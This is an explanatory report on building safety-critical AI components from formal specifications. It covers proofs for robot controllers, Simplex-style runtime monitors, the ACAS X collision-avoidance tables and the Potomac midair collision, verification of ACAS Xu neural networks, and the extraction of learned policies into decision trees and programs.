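# Could safety-critical parts of AI systems be compiled from specifications rather than trained?

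## What it means to compile a component, and what a guarantee covers

An AI system usually combines trained parts with parts that people wrote. To train a part, engineers choose a flexible mathematical function, now almost always a neural network, and adjust its numerical parameters until its outputs score well on examples or earn reward in a simulator. Training produces systems that recognise pedestrians and hold conversations, which nobody knows how to program directly, but it provides no statement of what the network will do in situations that training did not cover. To write a program, people must first know exactly what they want it to do, but they can then sometimes prove mathematically that it does so in every case.

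In this report, a *learned component* is a part that gets its behaviour from training on data or rewards. A *specification* is a precise statement, usually in logic or mathematics, of what a component must or must never do. A *compiled component* is a part that someone wrote by hand, or that an algorithm derived from a specification, without fitting anything to data. The term comes from programming, where a compiler turns source text into machine instructions; here the specification is the source text. An *interface* is the point where a compiled and a learned component exchange information, such as a list of detected objects or a proposed action. *Rules* are an organisation's written requirements, and somebody has to turn them into a specification before anyone can prove anything about them.

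### A robot and a marked zone

Suppose a warehouse robot must keep out of a zone marked on the floor. One team trains it in simulation, rewarding each delivery and penalising each crossing of the line. After enough runs, the network has a *policy*, a mapping from situations to actions, that seldom crosses the line in the runs the team tried. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that testing and simulation can reveal bugs but cannot show their absence. A driving experiment by Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, shows how much ordinary training can miss. They trained a network to follow another car along a simulated highway, then ran a verification tool that searches for every unsafe choice the network could make. After 3.6 hours they had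 538 examples of unsafe behaviour in the simulator's default environment, including a crash that braking could have avoided.

A second team writes the robot's controller. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy controller that fits the task. Let d be the distance to the line, V the top speed, and T the longest time between two decisions. If d ≥ T·V, the robot may choose any speed from zero to V. Otherwise it stops. With a top speed of 2 metres per second and a decision every half second, the robot needs at least a metre of clearance to move.

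The proof takes a few lines. Assume the robot has not crossed the line when a cycle begins, so d ≥ 0. If it drives, it covers at most T·V before the next decision, and it had at least that much room. If it stops, d does not change. Either way d ≥ 0 when the next cycle begins, and the argument repeats. In differential dynamic logic, a notation for programs that mix computer decisions with continuous motion, the result reads:

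d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ T ≥ 0 → [(control; motion)*] d ≥ 0

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", and the star means any number of repetitions. So the guarantee covers every run, however many cycles it lasts, for any top speed and reaction time.

The toy controller is more restrictive than it needs to be, though. Within a metre of the line, the robot cannot move even slowly, because the controller's condition tests the top speed. Prebet and colleagues use a condition that tests the speed the controller has chosen. At 0.6 metres from the line, the toy controller halts, while theirs allows any approach slower than 1.2 metres per second, and both keep the robot from crossing the line. A compiled component's *capability cost* is the performance, speed or coverage that designers lose, and the engineering effort they spend, by using it where a learned one could serve. Part of that cost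 depends on how loose a condition they manage to prove safe. Part of it is the effort of the proof itself. For a realistic robot that accelerates and steers, Bohrer and colleagues needed 279 manual interactions with their theorem prover to show that the robot stays safe, and another 589 to show that it can still reach its goal. The second property needs its own proof because a robot could stay safe by never moving.

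### What the proof rests on

The toy robot stops instantly. Real ones have brakes, and Mitsch and colleagues derive the clearance that a braking robot needs from a stationary obstacle:

clearance > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·v)

Here v is the current speed, b the braking power, A the maximum acceleration and ε the longest delay before the next decision. The first term is the braking distance. The second allows for a robot that accelerates throughout the delay and then has to brake from a higher speed. At 2 metres per second, with b = 2, A = 1 and a delay of a tenth of a second, the robot needs about 1.31 metres. If obstacles may approach at up to 1 metre per second, the corresponding formula gives 2.46 metres, and the guarantee is weaker. The robot will not hit anything while it is moving, but something may still hit it once it has stopped.

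These assumptions about brakes, delays and obstacles make up the *environment model*, the formal description of the world against which the guarantee holds. Mitsch and colleagues stress that a proof cannot show whether the model is realistic. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note that for control systems generally, the guarantee no longer holds when the real system deviates significantly from the model. Prebet and colleagues found such a mismatch in a simulator, where their safety proof did not apply because the "brake" action differed from the one in their specification. In the specification, "brake" slowed the car. In the simulator's default configuration, it lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 received a new target of 15 and accelerated.

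Specifications also have gaps. Slides from Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof assistant, describe how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean's language and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data, provided the data fit the output limit. This theorem specifies compression well, but it doesn't cover running time or memory. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified zlib with malformed input. Over 105 million runs, the proved code produced no memory errors, but the testing found two bugs. One allowed a denial-of-service attack that no theorem ruled out, and the other was a buffer overflow in the runtime, the layer of ordinary C++ on which the proved program runs.

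The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold. It includes the specification, the environment model, layers such as that runtime, and the program that checks the proof. Checkers fail occasionally. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw, since patched, in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a bogus proof pass as checked. An advisory on Openwall (2026), a security site, records a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that both Lean and an independent checker accepted. Researchers found and traced these failures quickly, and a checker is a small program that many people inspect. Nobody inspects a particular robot's environment model as carefully. A formal proof also covers only what Hobbs and colleagues call verification ("Did we build the system right?"), not validation ("Did we build the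 right system?").

### Guarding a controller that nobody can verify

Most designers want a learned policy's speed and dexterity together with a written program's guarantee. The standard way to combine them, the Simplex architecture, is older than modern machine learning. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) proposed running new software with a trusted controller on standby. They wanted to help factories whose managers refused to change working control code because the last change had stopped production. They demonstrated the idea with an inverted pendulum whose control could improve but not get worse, even when they invited the audience to insert arbitrary bugs into the control program.

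*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) sets out the arrangement's three parts for a vehicle whose main controller is trained with reinforcement learning. A capable but untrusted controller proposes actions. A *monitor* checks each proposal and can block or replace it. A simple, trusted *fallback controller* takes over when the monitor rejects the learned controller. In the warehouse, the network proposes a speed, the monitor checks the clearance, and the fallback is the brake.

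*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast sorter they cannot verify and a slow one they can. They let the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then check in a single pass that the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow sorter sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast sorter does, and would be even if a person took its place.

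Driving is harder because no quick check can determine whether a steering command is correct. Sha proposes a weaker test of whether the fallback could still recover after the command. If it couldn't, the monitor rejects the command; otherwise the monitor allows it. Even this test is demanding. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. Engineers must therefore identify the set of states from which the fallback succeeds. If their estimate is too cautious, the monitor keeps interrupting a competent driver, and if it is too generous, the brakes come on too late. Work on this switching decision continues, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats switching logic that is both safe and performant as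 essential to Simplex.

The pattern works in deployed systems, at least where the physics is well understood. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller in this case was a person, but the monitor's design did not depend on that, which is why the same design appeals to people who work with neural networks. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe it as separating capability from authority, meaning that the learned part supplies the skill but can act only while the safety conditions hold.

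### Where a compiled part can sit

Guarding is one of four places a compiled component can occupy. The warehouse robot could have any of them.

| Place | In the robot | What training still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The whole decision-maker | A written program picks every speed | At most, the reading of the sensors |
| A guard around a learned part | A network proposes speeds and a monitor checks them | All driving inside the safe region |
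| Inside a learned model | The network's last layer gives zero probability to forbidden speeds | Everything up to that layer |
| The software underneath | A proved operating system keeps the network's process away from the motor controls | The entire policy |

Guards come in several forms. A shield limits the actions available to the learned controller but lets the controller choose among them. In the version Prebet and colleagues use, the system takes the network's most probable action among those that pass the test. Some driverless cars carry a second, conventionally written driving system alongside the learned one.

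The other rows of the table depend on the bottom one, because a guard cannot block a neural network's unsafe commands if the network can write to the motors directly. Sha lists the conditions a guard must meet to be of any use: faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must keep working through the faults that the designers planned for. In the 1995 design, the untrusted programs in a module could exchange messages only with one another and with a trusted safety unit, which handled their communication with other modules and perhaps device input and output as well. Sha and colleagues considered this restriction necessary for the safety unit to keep an untrusted program in a safe state.

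A component's place in the system does not determine how strong its assurance is. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) ranks assurances from weak to strong. (Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning.) The weakest assurances come from networks that engineers train without stated requirements and must validate from outside. The middle of the scale includes requirements that act as soft or hard constraints during learning, layers that give forbidden outputs zero probability, and checks on the finished network. The strongest assurances come from architectures that make violations impossible. A soft constraint in training only makes violations rarer, so it provides no guarantee. The paper also observes that commercial AI products already surround their networks with hand-written "glue code". This code counts as compiled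 in the sense used here, but it usually has no formal specification, so nobody can prove much about it.

### A bound on harm

Suppose a system has a compiled part with a sound proof, and the system nevertheless causes harm. Suppose also that the compiled part had a true reading of the world, that the world behaved as the environment model allows, and that the action passed through the compiled part. Then the theorem applied and the specification held. If the specification excluded this harm, the harm could not have happened. So at least one of four things went wrong, and since the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities,

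P(harm) ≤ P(wrong reading of the world) + P(world outside the model) + P(specification omits the harm) + P(action bypasses the compiled part)

The inequality holds whether or not the failures are independent, but it assumes that the proof is sound and that the machine runs the program the engineers proved correct. If either assumption is in doubt, the inequality needs a fifth term for coding and checking errors.

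Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot misjudges its distance from the line in one delivery in a thousand. The floor is slicker than the model allows in two deliveries in ten thousand, a harm the specification never mentioned, such as a dropped crate, occurs in one in ten thousand, and a command reaches the motors unchecked in one in a hundred thousand. These add up to a bound of 0.00131 on the probability of harm per delivery. A leftover coding bug that strikes once in a hundred thousand deliveries would raise the bound to 0.00132, so proving the code free of that bug improves it by less than one per cent. Halving the misjudged distances improves it by 38 per cent. If the bug instead struck one delivery in a hundred, removing it would shrink the bound more than eightfold. The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, since most misjudged distances occur far from the line and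 hurt nobody.

Few measurements exist, but Bohrer and colleagues report some from simulated drives by several controllers and by human drivers. Control decisions failed the monitor's test at rates between 0.1% and 4.7%. The simulated physics departed from the environment model far more often, at rates between about 4% and 66%. No safety violation occurred, which is encouraging, but the guarantees assumed perfect sensing and so omitted the first term of the bound. The rates also varied with the driver. On the course with tight turns, the physics departed from the model about 4% of the time with one type of controller at its slowest setting and 11% at its fastest. The second term therefore depends on the controller as well as the environment, because an aggressive learned policy can steer the system into situations where the proof no longer applies.

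The first term mostly concerns interfaces. Zheng and colleagues warn that when perception turns camera images into symbols such as "pedestrian, four metres ahead", an error can fit the required format and still invalidate all the reasoning downstream. They want learned components to pass on their uncertainty and to report "unknown" when conditions fall outside their competence. This helps only if the uncertainty estimates are reliable.

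The inequality doesn't measure what the designers gave up to get the guarantee, so the first question about any compiled component is what capability was given up for it. The second is how well it worked where it met learned parts, whose outputs it often has to accept without verification. The third is whether it constrained everything the system did or only the behaviour that passed through it. For example, a flawless limit on where a robot drives doesn't stop the robot from parking at the line and reaching across with its arm.

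## Aircraft collision avoidance computed from a model

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a backup for when air traffic control and the pilots' own eyes have failed to keep two aircraft apart. TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radios that report altitude, and issues two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory warns the crew that another aircraft may be a threat, and a resolution advisory gives them an instruction, such as to climb or descend. Certain US commercial aircraft have had to carry the current version, TCAS II, since 1993, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents.

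Engineers wrote the TCAS logic by hand over many years. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a technical report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes the logic as having many parameters tuned to varying extents and heuristic rules whose justification has been lost. TCAS is a compiled component, but an engineer who wants to change one of those rules has no statement of its purpose.

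The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed the successor, ACAS X, using a different method. Its designers write a model of how aircraft and pilots behave and assign a penalty to each outcome, and an algorithm computes the advice from these. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that the problem is hard because sensors are noisy and pilots and aircraft vary in how they respond. The model therefore has to work with probabilities.

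### Computing the advice backwards

The model is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here, the relative positions and speeds of two aircraft), a set of actions (the possible advisories, including none), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a cost for each event. Dynamic programming solves it from the end. Let J_k(s) be the lowest expected cost from state s when k steps remain before the aircraft pass each other. The Bellman equation gives:

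J_k(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J_{k−1}(s′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows, and the sum runs over every possible s′. With no steps left, there is no action to choose, so J_0 is the cost of a near collision if one occurs and zero otherwise. The algorithm computes J_1 from J_0, then J_2 from J_1, and records the best action for every state at each step.

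In an invented example, an encounter has three steps left. The aircraft are either in conflict or clear, and once clear they stay clear with no further penalty. Without an alert, a conflict has an even chance of resolving during each step. An alert adds a penalty of 1 and resolves the conflict nine times in ten. A conflict that remains at the end adds a penalty of 100.

| Steps left | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of alerting | Best action |
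|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11 | Alert |
| 2 | 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 | 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.1 | Alert |
| 3 | 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.05 | 1 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 1.21 | Wait |

The computed policy is to wait for one step and then alert for as long as the conflict lasts. It follows from the penalties assigned to alerts and near collisions, not from a rule that someone wrote. If the penalty for a near collision were more than 140 times the penalty for an alert, the same calculation would produce a policy of alerting immediately.

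*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* describes the full-sized version. The designers divide the possible states into a grid, assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision and a small one to an alert, and store the optimised values in a table. This table is the compiled program, with the model and penalties as its source code. In flight, the system interpolates between grid points and chooses the action with the best value, with some heuristics added.

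Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the method works very well in experiments but is hard to scale to more dimensions. A grid with 20 values per variable has 3.2 million states for five variables and 1.28 billion for seven.

### Where the advice is provably safe

The Bellman equation finds the advisory with the lowest average cost. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) looked instead for the positions from which an advisory is certain to prevent a near collision if the pilot follows it and the aircraft move as the model assumes. They used KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, the notation used for the warehouse robot's guarantee.

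*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) describes the geometry of the proof. The aircraft's bounds form an imaginary hockey puck with radius r_p and half-height h_p. A suitable frame of reference reduces the encounter to a side view, with one horizontal and one vertical distance. Let r be the horizontal distance to an intruder in level flight, h its height above the aircraft receiving the advice, v the closing speed, and z(t) the height that aircraft has gained after t seconds of following the advisory. In simplified form, the advisory is safe if at every future time t:

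|r − v·t| > r_p or |h − z(t)| > h_p

In words, whenever the aircraft are too close horizontally, they must be far enough apart vertically.

Suppose the puck has a radius of 500 feet and a half-height of 100 feet. The intruder is 10,500 feet ahead and 300 feet higher, closing at 500 feet per second, so the two aircraft will be within 500 feet horizontally from second 20 to second 22. The advisory is to climb past the intruder at 25 feet per second. A pilot in level flight who responds at once, accelerating upwards at 8 feet per second squared, gains 461 feet by second 20 and is then 161 feet above the intruder. A pilot who responds five seconds later gains only 336 feet and is 36 feet above it, which is a near collision because the gap is less than 100 feet. Since the same advisory in the same position can be safe or unsafe depending on how quickly the pilot responds, every safe region depends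 on an assumption about reaction time.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the main theorem:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

L is the condition that the current advisory will stay safe if no other follows, and "init" is a set of simple starting assumptions. In each cycle, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test ?L, or keeps the old one ("skip"). The aircraft then accelerates and moves. No collision occurs, however many times this cycle repeats.

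In this form, L refers to every future moment, which suits a proof but is awkward to evaluate across a huge table. The researchers therefore also derived an explicit version of the region. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* reports that the proof required on the order of hundreds of hours of human interaction, and it offers a way to generate the explicit formula automatically.

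The team compared these explicit regions with the advice in the actual ACAS X table. Parts of the table passed, but elsewhere they found counterexamples, states in which the table's advice did not guarantee safety. Aircraft in a state outside L may still avoid a collision, because L requires a single advisory to suffice, while the real system can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. But the theorem does not guarantee safety in those states, so designers have to examine them individually.

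### Why an optimal table can be unsafe

Counterexamples can turn up even if the optimiser made no mistake. In the three-step encounter, the optimal policy ends in a near collision with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, compared with 0.001 for a policy that alerts from the start. The optimal policy is five times as risky, but it issues about half as many alerts on average (0.55 against 1.11), so its expected total penalty is lower under the stated values. Raising the penalty for a near collision changes this balance, but no finite penalty can express the requirement that a near collision must not happen, as a theorem can.

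The computed advice also depends on how the model assumes pilots respond to alerts. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, note that earlier work optimised the logic for pilots who respond to every alert in the same predictable way, and that real departures from this pattern can degrade safety. In the toy encounter, for example, if alerts resolve the conflict only six times in ten, the table's policy of waiting one step ends in a near collision with probability 0.08, sixteen times the figure its designers expected. If they had used six in ten in the model, the computed policy would have been to alert immediately. The paper's remedy is to include uncertainty about pilot responses in the model before optimising.

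The grid also introduces errors. The optimiser works on a simplified set of states, but real aircraft fly between the grid points, where interpolation can produce an advisory that an exact calculation would not. Heuristics applied to the table's output can then change the advisory again.

The proofs also make simplifications. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) says that earlier analyses severely restricted how the intruder could manoeuvre, and instead treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions. KeYmaera X offers a partial safeguard for cases no model anticipated. *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* describes how the tool generates monitors, each proved correct, that check a running system against its model. Such a monitor can detect an intruder behaving in a way the proof excluded, but by then the crew may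 have little time to respond.

### Compressing the drone version into neural networks

ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns. Its lookup table takes up about 2 gigabytes, and *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) reports that neural networks taking up less than 3 megabytes can replace it. Engineers replaced the compiled table with learned networks mainly to save memory and lookup time, whereas other researchers turn learned policies into programs.

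The prototype uses 45 networks, each handling one combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation (*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, 2026). The other five inputs are the distance and angle to the intruder, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft (*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, 2021). Each network passes these five inputs through six hidden layers of 50 neurons and produces five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, for a total of about 600,000.

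Any guarantee about the table does not carry over to the network trained to approximate it. The system acts on whichever advisory has the best score, so where two scores are nearly equal, a tiny training error can change the advisory from "left" to "right". *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) reproduces a comparison in which the network has unsafe regions that the original table lacks.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could search such a network exhaustively. The network's neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, x), passing on a positive input unchanged and replacing a negative one with zero. For any fixed choice of which neurons pass on their input and which output zero, the whole network reduces to linear arithmetic. Suppose a network computes y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 2. To check the claim that y never exceeds 2, the solver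 looks for a counterexample with y > 2. If x is zero or positive, the second unit outputs zero and y = x, which is at most 2. If x is negative, the first unit outputs zero and y = −x, which is at most 1. No counterexample exists, so the claim holds for every x in the range.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, and checking up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations one by one is impossible. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains how Reluplex avoids checking most of them. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture for guarding controllers. The solver temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits the problem into "passing" and "blocking" cases only when repair fails to resolve them. Often it needs no split. The implementation uses floating-point arithmetic,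 which rounds, so the solver's numerical code becomes part of the trusted base.

The researchers wrote ten properties for the networks, each of which constrains the scores for inputs in some region. One property requires that the network not choose "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and flying towards the drone. Reluplex proved that this property held for every network on which it was tested. Another requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and much slower, and Reluplex found violations in nearly all the networks tested. Such a violation would more likely cause a needless turn than a crash, but it shows that a network can depart from its designers' intentions across a whole class of ordinary situations.

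Solvers have since become faster. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) found Reluplex slower than its successor Marabou and other tools on the same networks. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* instead checked much smaller networks, with two hidden layers of ten neurons and a known bound on how far they differ from the originals. Across 27 networks, nine cases remained uncertain and needed a check on the full network, but the method still reduced the total time considerably.

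But all ten properties concern a single reading and a single response. A collision develops over many advisories, and each one changes the geometry that the next network receives as input, so the networks could satisfy every property at every step and the aircraft could still hit the intruder. A closed-loop check follows the networks and the aircraft together through the encounter. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) did this by dividing the possible states into small cells and working backwards from collisions. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the original networks steered the drone into a collision. The result concerns an early prototype, not a certified product, but it means that years of successful checks on individual properties had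 not established that the system would prevent collisions.

Binary decision diagrams are an alternative to retraining or repairing the networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* explores this data structure, which saves space by storing repeated parts of a decision table only once. A decision diagram can represent a finite table exactly, and when it does, anything proved about the original table also holds for the compressed version.

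### An alert that the specification switches off

Compared with the hand-written TCAS logic, the computed table cost no performance in simulation. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa, the airliner variant, improved safety by 20% and reduced the alerting rate by 65%. (The NTSB describes the ACAS X algorithms as based on machine learning. By the designers' account, they computed the logic from a model by dynamic programming, which makes it a compiled component.)

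Adoption has been much slower than the research. The ACAS Xa standard was complete in 2018, but no operational system was in service as of the NTSB's January 2026 report. Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment they could not certify in Europe, where regulators did not accept the standard until March 2025. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing ones indefinitely, and no regulation requires airlines to switch.

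The NTSB was investigating the collision on 29 January 2025 between an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac near Washington, which killed all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The airliner's TCAS II issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact, but the airline had trained its crews not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The system never issued a resolution advisory, because TCAS II suppresses them when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet. Wagner summarises the finding as "TCAS worked as designed".

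The designers set the cutoff because, in early versions, aircraft waiting on the ground to depart set off resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes those false alarms easier to prevent, but nobody adjusted the cutoff altitudes, and ACAS Xa uses the same ones. In a simulation of the accident, ACAS Xa gave the crew a traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier than TCAS II but, like TCAS II, could not issue an advisory to climb or descend.

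This failure belongs to the term for harms that the specification omits in the four-term bound on harm. A proof that the software matched its specification would have confirmed that it issued no resolution advisories below 900 feet. In Lincoln Laboratory's simulations for the NTSB, lowering that cutoff to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 65% with the old TCAS logic and by more than 90% with ACAS Xa. The researchers ran each configuration at least 100 times with varied surveillance errors, and assumed that pilots ignored traffic advisories and obeyed resolution advisories after five seconds. With the cutoff at 900 feet, neither system could issue the resolution advisory that the simulated pilots would have obeyed. However, these figures describe a single encounter and do not show how many false alarms a lower cutoff would cause on ordinary approaches.

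In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. It also asked the FAA to evaluate lower cutoffs for ACAS Xa and require them if they proved safe. The ALERT Act, a bill that responds to the accident, would require the evaluation, but the NTSB objects that it leaves the next step to a rulemaking committee. *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses ‘Unacceptable’* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September the board had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, but does not specify whether those on ACAS X were among them.

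Even with a lower cutoff, ACAS Xa could not prevent every collision. It advises a crew who may respond late or not at all, and it offers no protection against an aircraft whose transponder is switched off.

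## Game and driving policies written as programs

Engineers turned the drone version of ACAS X from a table into neural networks to save memory. Other researchers have worked in the opposite direction, starting with a trained network, or only a description of the task, and producing a program that makes every decision. They want a policy that people can read and a solver can check, but the program may lose some of the network's skill.

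Most of these programs are compiled only in a loose sense. A person or a language model sets the form the program may take, but an algorithm often fits its branches or numbers to data, much as training does. People usually write the specification later, when they try to prove something about the finished program.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree picks an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle. Each test and each final action is a node. Solvers can analyse a tree much more easily than a network, but good trees are hard to train directly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore trained a network first and used it as a teacher. Their algorithm, VIPER, also needs an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows if the player takes action a in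 state s and then plays as the teacher would. V(s) is the total if the teacher chooses that first action too. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Play several games with the teacher, recording each state and the teacher's action there.
2. Draw a sample of the recorded states, giving each a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is what the worst action in that state would cost.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the teacher's action in the sampled states.
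4. Play several games with the tree. For each state it reaches, record what the teacher would have done, add this to the records and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 is needed because the tree's mistakes lead to states that never come up in the teacher's games. Step 2 concentrates the tree's nodes on states where a wrong action loses the most points. As an invented example, suppose that when the ball in Pong is moving away, the best action is worth 10 points and the worst 9.98, but when the ball is about to pass the paddle, the best is worth 10 and the worst 9. The second state gets fifty times the weight of the first. On Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that played perfectly, while a similar method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes.

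| Task | Tree size | Score | What the researchers verified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21 out of 21 | How far the inputs can shift without changing the action, at five states | Under 3 seconds per state |
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes | 250 out of 250 | The paddle never misses the ball (after a repair) | Under 5 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 3 nodes | 200 out of 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps | 1.5 seconds |
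| Half-cheetah | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 (teacher: 4,189) | Nothing | – |

In cart-pole, the policy pushes a cart to keep a hinged pole upright, and in half-cheetah it controls a simulated two-legged runner. The trees lost no performance on the three simpler tasks and about 4% on half-cheetah, where the tree needed nearly ten thousand nodes.

The verified properties vary in strength. Bastani and colleagues had no model of the Atari game's dynamics, so they could not prove that the tree would win. They checked only that small changes in its inputs would not alter its action. When Reluplex ran the same check on a network playing the same game, it took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

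For toy Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box with one paddle at the bottom, the researchers wrote the dynamics themselves. They tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen and moving down will be moving up again within 40 steps. That is enough time because the screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step. The ball then returns to the upper half, and the argument repeats. But the solver found a counterexample in which a ball that starts close to the side of the screen makes the paddle swing back and forth and miss, even though the decision tree controlling the paddle had scored perfectly over 50 test games. The proof succeeded when the researchers either added one node at the top of the tree or made the paddle slightly longer. The neural network that the tree was trained to imitate did not fail on this counterexample, but the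 researchers could not tell whether it failed on others.

The cart-pole proof covers only ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also wanted to show that the controller brings the pole to rest. Neither the tree nor its neural teacher brought it to rest, because a perfect score requires only that the pole not fall. They proved this property only for a tree copied from a classical controller, and only for states very close to upright.

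### Searching for a racing driver

A decision tree is a rigid form of program. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, let a person design a small programming language for policies, together with a "sketch", a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. They tested the idea in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Their sketch allowed if-then-else choices among PID controllers, a standard engineering device that computes a command from the current error, the recent accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The search found this program for the accelerator:

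acceleration = 3.97 × (target − rpm) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of target − rpm) + 48.79 × (previous rpm − current rpm)

Here rpm is a scaled reading of engine speed. The target is 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line and 0.40 otherwise, so the engine runs slightly faster when the car is well centred. The program uses two of the 29 available sensors.

As in VIPER, a trained network acts as the teacher. The search lists possible program shapes, shortest first, and tunes the numbers in each until the program's commands resemble the teacher's on recorded driving. It then runs the best program in a race, records what the teacher would have done in the situations that arose, and searches again until the reward stops improving. Without the teacher, the search found only a slow driving program for the easier track and none for the harder one within twelve hours.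 Without the sketch, it found none for either track.

The readable program was slower than its teacher network. On the easier training track, CG-Speedway-1, it took 61.6 seconds per lap against the network's 54.3, and on the harder one, Aalborg, it was 45% slower. But it completed four tracks it had never been trained on, and the network crashed on all four. It also handled sensor faults better. When the researchers blocked its two sensors half the time on the easier track, it drove 1,976 metres before crashing, compared with 21 for the network.

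Verma and colleagues proved only modest properties of the driving program, none of which guaranteed that the car would stay on the track. They showed that when the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, two successive acceleration commands differ by less than 0.49. They also proved that acceleration commands stay between about −55 and 53, but conceded that such bounds were "not very useful" because the simulator clips commands anyway.

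### Whether the comparison was fair to networks

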